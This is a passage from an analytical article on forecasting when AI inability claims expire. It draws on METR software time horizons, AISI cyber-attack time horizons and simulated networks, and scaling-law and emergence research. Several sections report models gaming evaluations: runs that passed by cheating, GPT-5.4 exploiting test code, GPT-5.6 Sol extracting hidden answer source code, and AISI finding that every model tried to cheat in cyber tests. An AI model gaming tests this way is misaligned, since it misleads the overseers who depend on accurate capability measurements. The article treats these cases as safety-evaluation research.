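Suppose the safeguards take six months to build and test. With the 2.5th percentile of 8.5 months and a two-month internal lead, the developer has to start about two weeks after the evaluation (8.5 − 2 − 6 = 0.5 months). With the central estimate, it would seem to have almost eight months before it had to start.

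P is an assumption here, and usually only the developer can estimate it. P can matter as much as the forecast. If preparation took nine months instead of six, the starting date would already have passed when METR published its evaluation.

### METR's forecast for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In November 2025, METR used a more careful version of this calculation to assess whether OpenAI's models could, within six months, speed up AI researchers more than tenfold or survive on their own while evading attempts to shut them down. It concluded that both were unlikely if the trend held.

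METR first checked whether the model was on trend. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 2 hours 42 minutes was a modest rise from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, and fell between the predictions of the seven-month and four-month trends. METR then estimated how high the horizon might go:

1. It resampled its data at random many times, using a hierarchical bootstrap. This draws families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then individual attempts. Each resample gave a horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a growth rate for OpenAI's models over the preceding years.
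2. In each resample, it extended the horizon into the future at that growth rate. It placed the starting point 60 days in the past, in case OpenAI had had an equally capable model internally before the release.
3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projected horizons.

The result was a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026.

Taking a high percentile of the horizon is the same as taking an early percentile of the crossing date. If 2.5% of the projections are above 20 hours on some date, then 2.5% of them have crossed 20 hours by that date. METR's 60-day shift already accounts for the internal lead, so a developer using this forecast would count the lead twice by subtracting it again.

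Unlike the formula, the bootstrap accounts for any correlation between errors in the horizon and the growth rate, because each resample provides both. It also avoids combining two pessimistic assumptions, as the last row of the table does. That row uses the top of the horizon's interval and the faster trend, and so reaches 17 to 21 hours during April 2026. Few resamples would pair such a long horizon with such fast growth, which is probably one reason METR's worst case is lower.

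METR set its upper bound at 20 hours rather than 13 hours 25 minutes, noting that there are many ways to extrapolate and that most of those based on the trend stay below 20 hours. The margin also covers a small gap in the dates, since the lower figure was for April and the six months after the evaluation end on 19 May, some weeks later. At a four-month doubling time, the worst case would have risen to between 15 and 18 hours by then.

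Outsiders cannot check some of the support for the bound. METR chose the 60-day shift before OpenAI had told it anything about OpenAI's internal models. OpenAI later shared confidential information, which METR said justified the 20-hour bound. METR also relied on OpenAI's unverified assurances that the company had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically and that nobody had suppressed the model's capabilities.

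### The condition that the trend holds

METR made its forecast on the condition that the trend didn't break, and named a major algorithmic advance or an especially large increase in computing power as possible causes of a break. The 97.5th percentile therefore applies only if the old trend continues. If there were a 10% chance of a trend break in the six months, and a break would push the horizon past the bound half the time, the total chance of exceeding the bound would be 0.9 × 2.5% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 7%, nearly three times the nominal 2.5%. METR didn't estimate the chance of a break, and it pointed out that it had been making forward projections for only about eight months.

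A condition like this, if too broad, can make a safety claim empty. In its earlier assessment of GPT-5, METR limited its conclusion to "incremental development", meaning an improvement no larger than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. Rapid progress could not make that claim expire, because the claim did not cover it. METR acknowledged the circularity and defined the period in calendar time in the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report. The new forecast still excluded trend breaks, but readers could compare it with what happened by a given date.

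METR also tested how much the current horizon depended on its scoring. The horizon rose to about 3 hours 50 minutes when METR counted runs that passed by cheating as successes rather than failures, and to 3 hours 28 minutes when it instead removed seven faulty tasks. Doing both raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours.

METR called even this result far from concerning, but the top of that interval leaves almost no margin for an expiry date. It is 0.2 doublings below 20 hours, which is 24 days at a four-month doubling time. With a 60-day internal lead, OpenAI would have had a 20-hour model before METR published the report.

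There are good reasons not to take this extreme case as the forecast. The cheating was unambiguous, and METR looked for faulty tasks only among failed runs, so removing those tasks could only improve the model's result. The model also failed all five attempts at each of two programming projects that METR thought would take a skilled person more than 20 hours. Those attempts include runs with an earlier version of the model.

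### What METR measured by spring 2026

The forecast is hard to check against later results because METR changed its tasks in January 2026. The worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes applied to the old tasks, while the later results come from Time Horizon 1.1, which uses the new tasks. In METR's comparison, the change raised Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by 11% and GPT-5's by 55%. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's rose by 37%, from an updated 2 hours 53 minutes on the old tasks to 3 hours 57 minutes on the new ones.

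Raising the worst case by 11% to 55% gives about 15 to 21 hours on the new tasks. METR's correction in March 2026 then lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which extends the range down to about 12 hours. This conversion is rough because the new tasks raised some models' horizons more than others'. A fairer test would repeat the whole bootstrap with the new data.

The results for OpenAI's public models were well below the range:

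| Model | Release | 50% horizon, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 3h57m |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6h34m |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 6h30m |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5h42m |

METR first published the figures for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex before the March correction. Even with no reduction, the highest horizon in the table is about half the lowest converted value of the worst case. Any reduction would put these models' horizons further below the bound.

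The forecast therefore held for the OpenAI models that METR measured. This is weak evidence that the method is well calibrated, because a 97.5th percentile bound should hold 39 times out of 40, and one set much too high would also have held. The results are equally weak evidence about whether the doubling time was four months or seven. Starting from 3 hours 57 minutes in November, a four-month doubling time predicts just under 8 hours by March, and a seven-month one predicts just under 6. GPT-5.4 came closer to the seven-month prediction, but GPT-5.2 had already passed 6 hours in December. Errors of a factor of two in each measurement are large enough to hide the difference.

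The measurements also leave out some of the models the forecast was meant to cover. METR lists GPT-5.5 among recent models with no published horizon, and its list covers only public models, whereas the bound also applied to models OpenAI had not yet released. The next OpenAI model with a result, GPT-5.6 Sol, came after the six months ended. In June, METR (2026) estimated its horizon at 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. If OpenAI had a two-month lead, it could have had a similar model by late April. The estimate is below the converted worst case, but the interval extends well above it.

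How evaluators treat cheating matters more now than it did in November 2025. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news report by Smith, gives GPT-5.4 a horizon of 5.7 hours under standard scoring and about 13 hours if runs that exploited the test code count as successes. The higher number is close to METR's original worst case and inside the converted range. METR's forecast counted cheating as failure, so 5.7 hours is the right figure to compare with it.

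For GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as success rather than failure raises METR's time-horizon estimate from 11.3 hours to more than 270, a difference of at least 4.6 doublings, or 18 months at a four-month doubling time. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Leaving out the cheating runs gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these numbers a robust measurement. It relied on other test results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. An expiry date calculated from Sol's horizon would depend mostly on how cheating is scored.

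Anthropic's models came much closer to the bound than OpenAI's did. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes after the correction. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview followed in April with a horizon of probably at least 16 hours. That is above the original bound of 13 hours 25 minutes but within the converted range of 12 to 21 hours, so it is unclear from the data whether Mythos Preview exceeded the worst case.

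METR's forecast covered only OpenAI's models, so it did not fail even if Mythos Preview was above the bound. But a developer that had used the forecast to support a claim about every company's models would have had little margin left by February, and perhaps none by April.

In December 2025, METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart with a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The upper end of the confidence interval was about 21 hours, so a cautious expiry date for a claim based on the 20-hour threshold had already passed. In January, METR remeasured the same model with the longer tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, which reduced the upper end to about 12 hours. At a four-month doubling time, this moved the cautious expiry date to almost three months after the model's release. Allowing for a two-month internal lead reduces that to one month.

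Neither set of tasks could have reliably shown when a model crossed 20 hours. METR estimated the highest horizon the old tasks could measure by imagining an agent that did as well on each task as the best real agent had. That agent's horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. Measurements from the new tasks are unreliable above 16 hours, so METR could not tell whether Mythos Preview had crossed 20 hours.

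## Task-length trends in cyberattack capability

METR's trend covers software work in general, so it bears only indirectly on a claim that a model cannot carry out cyberattacks. The best public trend for a dangerous capability is probably in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons on cyber tasks directly. AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 within about three months, and two models released after that were well above both trends.

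### How AISI measures cyber time horizons

AISI uses a "narrow" suite of self-contained tasks that each require the model to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. The tasks cover only some of the skills a real attack needs. AISI largely follows METR's method. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' time estimates for the rest. It then calculated each model's 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

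AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task. This is a small budget, but it lets AISI compare old and new models on equal terms. Without the limit, the newest models pass so many of the tasks that AISI cannot calculate a horizon for them.

The cap makes models look less capable than they are, especially on long tasks. In its later study of computing budgets, AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time the task takes a human. An hour-long task takes millions of tokens, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. Models solved about 8% of the cyber tasks only when given budgets of 10 million tokens or more.

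Raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million increases the time horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. That is 2.8 doublings, or 13 months of progress at 4.7 months per doubling. The larger budget also makes the trend for models from the past year about 60% steeper, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. If the 4.7-month trend steepened by the same ratio, its doubling time would be about 2.9 months.

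A developer that calculates an expiry date from the capped trend therefore starts from too low a horizon and assumes too slow a pace, and both errors make the date too late.

### The revision from 8 months to 4.7

AISI made the 8-month estimate of the doubling time in November 2025 and published it the next month. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the length of cyber tasks that models could complete half the time had grown from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI called eight months an estimated upper bound and warned readers not to treat the report as a forecast. An upper bound on the doubling time gives the latest plausible expiry date, so a developer that used eight months as its central estimate would have been too optimistic about how long its claim would last.

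In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon for cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Part of the difference probably comes from the choice of period, since METR's doubling time also gets shorter when the trend starts later. AISI calculated that METR's 80% horizons for software tasks had doubled at a similar rate over the same period, every 4.2 months.

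AISI also checked whether the new estimate depended on any one model. It left out each model in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The check doesn't show how much the estimate depends on the choice of tasks or the token cap, which were the same every time.

The revision brings the crossing date forward by 3.3 months for each doubling that remains:

| Doublings left | Time at 8 months each | Time at 4.7 months each | Change in the date |
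|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 months | 9.4 months | 6.6 months earlier |
| 4 | 32 months | 18.8 months | 13.2 months earlier |
| 6 | 48 months | 28.2 months | 19.8 months earlier |

Suppose that in November 2025 a threshold was four doublings away, at 16 times the horizon of the best models. Models would reach it in July 2028 at the old pace and in June 2027 at the new pace. A developer that switched to the new estimate in February 2026 would have cut its forecast of the time left from 29 months to about 16. Doubling times of 4.1 and 5.0 months give dates only 3.6 months apart, so a developer that took this range as the whole uncertainty would have been far too confident.

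### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed in April 2026. AISI found that both substantially exceeded the 8-month and 4.7-month trends, but was unsure whether they were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend.

The suite was too easy to show how far above the trends Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were. Only six of its tasks take a human eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and AISI has few human timings for any of the six. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the token cap. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with the cap, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap.

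Six tasks are too few to determine a model's horizon. Suppose a model reliably solves 80% of all possible tasks of this length and never solves the rest. If the six tasks were a random sample, it would have a 26% chance (0.8^6) of solving them all. A model with an 80% horizon of about ten hours therefore has a fair chance of a perfect score, and one with a horizon of ten days has a better chance, so the results set no useful upper limit on the horizon.

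AISI describes its fitted curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and says its evidence does not show "when AI will reach any particular capability threshold". A developer that uses these data to calculate an expiry date therefore has to defend its own assumption that the trend will continue.

### Independent estimates

Peters (2025), an independent researcher, applied METR's method to cyberattacks in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*. The paper used five sets of cyber tasks and found that task horizons doubled about every five months. The best models at the time had a 50% horizon of only six minutes. In *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), Peters lists weaknesses of this work, including that each model had only one attempt at each task.

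The project led to the creation of Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, according to Peters's grant update, *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*. Ten security professionals helped with Lyptus's larger study, which used 291 tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours with two million tokens. Raising the limit to ten million increased GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, so the token budget matters here as much as in AISI's tests.

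| Estimate | Period | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | Five years to mid-2025 | 50% | About 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | Early 2023 to 2025 | 50% and 80% | About 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |

The studies agree fairly well on how fast time horizons have grown in recent years, but disagree on how long they are. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex came out about eight months after Peters measured a horizon of six minutes. With a five-month doubling time, the horizon would have reached 18 minutes by then, a tenth of what Lyptus found. Differences in method probably explain most of that gap. Peters has acknowledged that the first study's human times, which came from one set of hacking challenges, may be a large part of why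 its horizons were so short.

A tenfold difference in level is 3.3 doublings, or about 17 months at Peters's pace, so two forecasters who agree about the speed of progress could still give expiry dates that far apart. They could reduce the gap by using the same tasks and human timings for both the threshold and the trend.

### Simulated networks

A model that passes separate tasks may still fail to combine them into an attack. AISI tests this in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the model has to attack from start to finish. In May 2026 AISI had two ranges, which is too few to calculate a time horizon. "The Last Ones", on which it had compared GPT-4o with Opus 4.6, simulates a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system. Both networks are small and undefended, and the model starts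 with access to them.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. The version that AISI tested first succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10 and was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

In ten attempts each, two models that both succeed 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes about one time in four. The later checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower is further evidence that it was better, and AISI concluded that a new version can change AISI's estimates without a new model release. An inability claim should therefore specify the checkpoint tested, because a claim about "Mythos Preview" could become false while the name stays the same.

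Results on the ranges also show that the token cap can hide a model's capabilities. AISI found that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test with the 2.5-million-token cap would have recorded a failure for every model.

Cheating could inflate the results. Every model in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* tried to cheat in some of the cyber tests. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and to its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated them.

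### Harder tests since May

AISI has not announced a new headline doubling time on its blog since May. Its newer results come mostly from harder tests and comparisons between models. Other evaluators' tests are also saturating, and Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes several groups replacing isolated challenges with more realistic operations.

AISI's hardest range so far is Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional research company. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant a route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results, which it published on 1 December. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) adds the number of runs:

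| Model | Runs that solved Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

All three models came out between July and November 2026. AISI had spent five months building the range, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. The success rate went from 0% to 100% with no intermediate result, so a forecaster who counted only solved runs would have had no warning from GPT-5.6 Sol.

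These runs used far more computation than the narrow suite allows. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and used 73 million tokens, 29 times the suite's cap of 2.5 million. It cost $168, which many attackers could afford.

After this result, a developer can no longer claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, is unable to compromise a hardened network without human help. It is still unclear whether the model could do so against defenders who respond, because Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team. Zero Energy was also smaller than most company networks, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. On the other hand, Zorz notes that better tools, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

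### When open-weight models catch up

Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by four months on average is for general capability. For cyber capability, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the delay at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. Lyptus found a delay of about 5.7 months.

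AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well on the narrow tasks as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the cyber ranges, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, but they more closely resemble a complete attack. An attempt with 100 million tokens cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with roughly $85 with either Anthropic model.

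AISI warned that this comparison could not show whether open models would match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A partial answer came within weeks, when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 16 July and planned to publish as open weights later that month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models.

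The delay therefore depends on how the developer words the threshold. Kimi K3 disproved the claim that no open model can complete this attack about three months after Mythos Preview's first success, but it could not complete the attack reliably, so a claim that no open model can do so reliably would have outlasted it.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the Zero Energy result with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC considers any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date, and expects open models to reach comparable capability during 2027. If AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months for the delay also holds for this harder task, open models would match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, between January and April 2027.

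## Predicting larger models from smaller and earlier ones

The forecasts described so far extend the trend in what the best models could do at each release date. A developer also knows how much computing power it will use to train its next model, and it can train much smaller versions first. If the capabilities of small models reliably predicted those of large ones, the developer could judge before training finished whether an inability claim would still hold for the new model.

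### Scaling laws for loss

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to its training compute, size or data. The best-established scaling laws predict loss. During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss.

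Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training text. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of real training runs. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model gets, because nobody can fully predict what a text will say next. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. If the developer divides its compute between N and D in the best way, the formula simplifies to:

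L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is training compute, b is negative and c is the irreducible loss. Suppose c is 1.5, a small model has a loss of 2.5, and each tenfold increase in compute removes 20% of the loss above 1.5. A model with 10,000 times the compute then has a loss of 1.5 + 0.8⁴, or about 1.91. It typically gives the right token a probability of 15%, compared with 8% for the small model.

Loss is easier to predict than a capability because it is averaged over a huge number of tokens, which leaves little noise, and because researchers can measure it in even the smallest model. A capability test may have only a few dozen tasks, and small models may fail all of them. But loss is hard to translate into a capability. A developer can't tell from a loss of 1.91 whether the model can exploit a software flaw.

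Loss laws still hold in 2026, but fitting them takes more care than many researchers assumed. Lourie and Cho's team fitted them to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models with up to 268 million. With 16 or fewer training configurations per model size (different learning rates, for example), they couldn't find a usable law. With 64 they found an imprecise one, and with 256 an accurate one. The predictions worked about one order of magnitude beyond the data. Beyond that, fits to different samples of runs diverged, mainly because their estimates of the irreducible loss varied.

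### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The best-known prediction of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted the formula for L(C) to models that had used at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's training compute. It very accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code, shortly after training began and without using any partial results.

OpenAI also predicted a capability, this time from models with up to 1/1,000 of the compute. HumanEval is a set of problems that ask for short Python functions, and the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that work. OpenAI found that the average of −log(pass rate) over a group of problems fell approximately as a power law in compute:

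−average log(pass rate) = α · C^(−k)

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) derives a very similar formula from the scaling law for loss. The chance of producing every token in a correct answer is the product of the tokens' probabilities, so the negative logarithm of that chance is the sum of their losses. The derivation assumes that a sufficiently capable model could solve the problem and that predictions of every token improve at the same rate.

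OpenAI registered its predictions of GPT-4's HumanEval performance before training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published graph shows a very accurate prediction for the third-easiest group. OpenAI reports that its predictions for the other five were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

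The missing 15 problems matter most for inability claims. OpenAI needed problems that every small model solved at least once in many attempts, because it couldn't otherwise estimate a pass rate. Inability claims usually concern tasks that current models never complete, so the method can't forecast performance on them.

On another task, Hindsight Neglect, accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the decline. A forecaster who had extended the trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse than its predecessors. The task is to judge whether a bet was worth taking, given its odds. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the examples shown to the model can mislead it, because every good bet in them wins and every bad bet loses. The model then has to judge a good bet that lost or a bad bet that won.

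### Abilities that appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of cases in which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and they concluded that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a test of three-digit addition and similar sums, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models improved suddenly at about 10²³.

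The Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows how an inability claim can go wrong. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. DeepMind's Chinchilla also failed, with about 5 × 10²³ training operations. Google's PaLM then succeeded with five times as many, 2.5 × 10²⁴, without the major change in architecture that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

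The way researchers score the tests may be part of the explanation. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that a model's chance of getting each token right usually improves smoothly, and that all-or-nothing scoring turns this into a jump. If a task has L steps and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, it completes the task with probability p^L.

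The table applies this to a 20-step task and five imaginary models, each of which fails half as often per step as the one before.

| Model | Success per step | Success on all 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.004% |
| B | 80% | 1.2% |
| C | 90% | 12% |
| D | 95% | 36% |
| E | 97.5% | 60% |

If evaluators give model B 20 attempts at the whole task, there is a 79% chance that they see no success at all. A and B then look equally incapable, and the successes of C and D seem sudden. Evaluators who score each step would see the failure rate per step fall from 40% for A to 20% for B. If the halving continued, they could predict D's 36% success rate on the whole task two models ahead. Success on single steps would be a precursor capability, an easier one that appears before the dangerous one. AISI does something similar when it reports how many of the 32 steps in its simulated corporate attack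 a model completes.

Schaeffer's team tested the idea on GPT-3 models with two kinds of arithmetic. When they counted only fully correct answers, ability on the longer problems appeared suddenly as the models got larger. When they counted the wrong digits in the same answers, it improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance on the all-or-nothing score. The team also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 benchmarks, appeared under two scoring rules, exact match with the target and multiple choice with no partial credit.

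The steps of a real attack are not independent. An agent may be able to retry a failed step, which makes success more likely than p^L. Or one step may need a skill the model lacks, and then the model fails every time, however well it does on the other 19.

Scoring also doesn't explain every jump. Wei and colleagues had already pointed out that emergence occurs on classification tasks with no chain of steps. Later work found cases that survive a change of metric:

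- *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two multiple-choice benchmarks started to improve only once loss had fallen below a certain level, even under continuous scoring.
- *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models that differ only in the random numbers used in training. Their results on an addition task fell into separate clusters, also under a continuous score. Two runs of the same size can therefore end up with different abilities.

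Smoother scoring can still give developers earlier warning, but it doesn't postpone the danger, because an attacker cares about whether the whole attack works.

### Multiple-choice tests

Multiple-choice scores can be hard to predict even when a model steadily gets better at producing the right answer. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem in five model families and twelve benchmarks.

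The usual way to score these models is to compare the probabilities they give to the listed answers. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the only wrong option 1%, with the rest spread over text that isn't on the list. It scores a point because the right answer is more probable. If a larger model gives the right answer 4% and the wrong one 5%, it scores zero, even though it is twice as likely to produce the right answer. To predict the score, a forecaster would have to predict the probability of every listed wrong answer too.

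Researchers calculated how closely models' results on each question correlated with training compute. On a science benchmark, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. When they measured the right answer's probability relative to the listed wrong answers, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Scoring each answer as right or wrong lowered the correlations further.

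The Brier score, a continuous measure of prediction error, didn't help with forecasting, although the 2023 paper had used it to make sudden jumps disappear. A smooth curve can still be hard to extrapolate. A developer that wants to forecast dangerous knowledge would do better to record the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, if the developer has access to it.

### Fine-tuning a small model to reveal an ability early

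If every existing model scores at chance on a task, a forecaster has no curve to extend. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) created one by fine-tuning models, which means training them further on examples of the task. They found that fine-tuned models begin to beat chance at a higher loss, meaning at an earlier stage of development, than models that see only a few examples in the prompt. More fine-tuning data moves this point even earlier.

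They worked backwards from this. They took versions of a 3-billion-parameter model saved at different stages of training, fine-tuned each with different amounts of data, and fitted a curve to the loss at which the ability appeared:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

D is now the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are fitted constants. They predicted when the ability would appear without fine-tuning by extending the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. They then checked the prediction against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

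The predictions were accurate on all four benchmarks, with errors of less than 0.1 in loss. To find out how early they could have made them, they removed the most advanced versions of the small model and repeated the fit:

| Benchmark | How much more compute the ability needed than the models used to predict it |
|---|---|
| MMLU (questions in 57 subjects) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
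| CoLA (grammatical judgements) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

This is far below the factor of 1,000 in the GPT-4 report, as Snell and colleagues acknowledge, but OpenAI was predicting performance on problems that small models could already sometimes solve. If the compute of large training runs doubles every nine months, a pace that Apollo Research's forecasting study takes from earlier research, factors of 1.9 to 4.3 correspond to a lead time of about 8 to 19 months. Better training methods would shorten the lead time, since developers would need less compute to reach the same loss.

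Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for a harder case, the APPS programming benchmark, where Meta's Llama 2 models solved almost none of the problems. They predicted that the ability to solve them would most likely appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion, so they couldn't check the prediction.

The method is only partly suited to dangerous capabilities. Evaluators need a few hundred examples of the task, which they can get for capture-the-flag challenges but would struggle to get for a long attack that combines many skills. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be less effective for agents that have to combine skills. They also don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability that was already there. If the ability was already there, an attacker who can fine-tune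 the model could bring it out too, and the inability claim may already be false.

### Learning from other developers' models

Few researchers can afford to train a whole series of models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead uses 77 existing public models from 21 families. A family, such as Llama 2, is a set of models of different sizes from one developer.

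Families differ in how much capability they get out of the same compute, so a single curve of scores against compute fits them badly. Ruan and colleagues first looked for a common measure of capability. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of benchmark scores that best account for the differences between models. The first combination, PC-1, explained nearly 80% of the variation and the first three together about 97%. With a single capability score S, their model has two parts:

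S = θ · log C + ν

log(P / (1 − P)) = β · S + γ

The constants θ and ν differ between families and describe how efficiently each family turns compute into capability. P is the success rate that the forecaster wants to predict on the harder task, and β and γ are the same for all families. The second equation gives an S-shaped curve like the one METR fits to task length.

Researchers used this method to predict several supposedly emergent abilities of larger models from models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from models weaker than GPT-3.5. Having many models helps, because what looks like a jump when there are only three or four sizes can turn out to be a steep but smooth curve when there are points in between.

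The method is more useful for replacing an expensive test than for predicting a date. To place a model from a new family on the curve, someone has to run the ordinary benchmarks on it, so the model must already exist. To look further ahead, a forecaster has to predict S as well.

### Apollo Research's forecasts for 2026

Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for safety risks, took that extra step in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares six ways of predicting the best models' benchmark scores. Each starts from either training compute or release date, and predicts the score either directly or by first predicting a measure of general capability. That measure is either PC-1 or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers.

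They tested the methods on 38 existing models by fitting each method to older models and predicting newer ones. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points.

| Starting point | Direct | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Release date probably did well because it reflects better training methods as well as more compute. Pimpale and colleagues used release date and Elo for their real forecasts, since most leading developers no longer publish training compute and nearly all leading models have an Elo rating. The backtest only weakly supports a forecast a year ahead, because some of its test periods were only two months long and each included few leading models.

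A February 2025 paper forecast results on three benchmarks. SWE-Bench Verified consists of real software bugs to fix, Cybench consists of security challenges, and RE-Bench consists of machine-learning research tasks on which a score of 1 matches the expert baseline. The paper gave separate forecasts for a simple agent and for the best publicly known setups.

| Benchmark | January 2026, simple agent | January 2026, best setup | Date of a high score | 95% interval |
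|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
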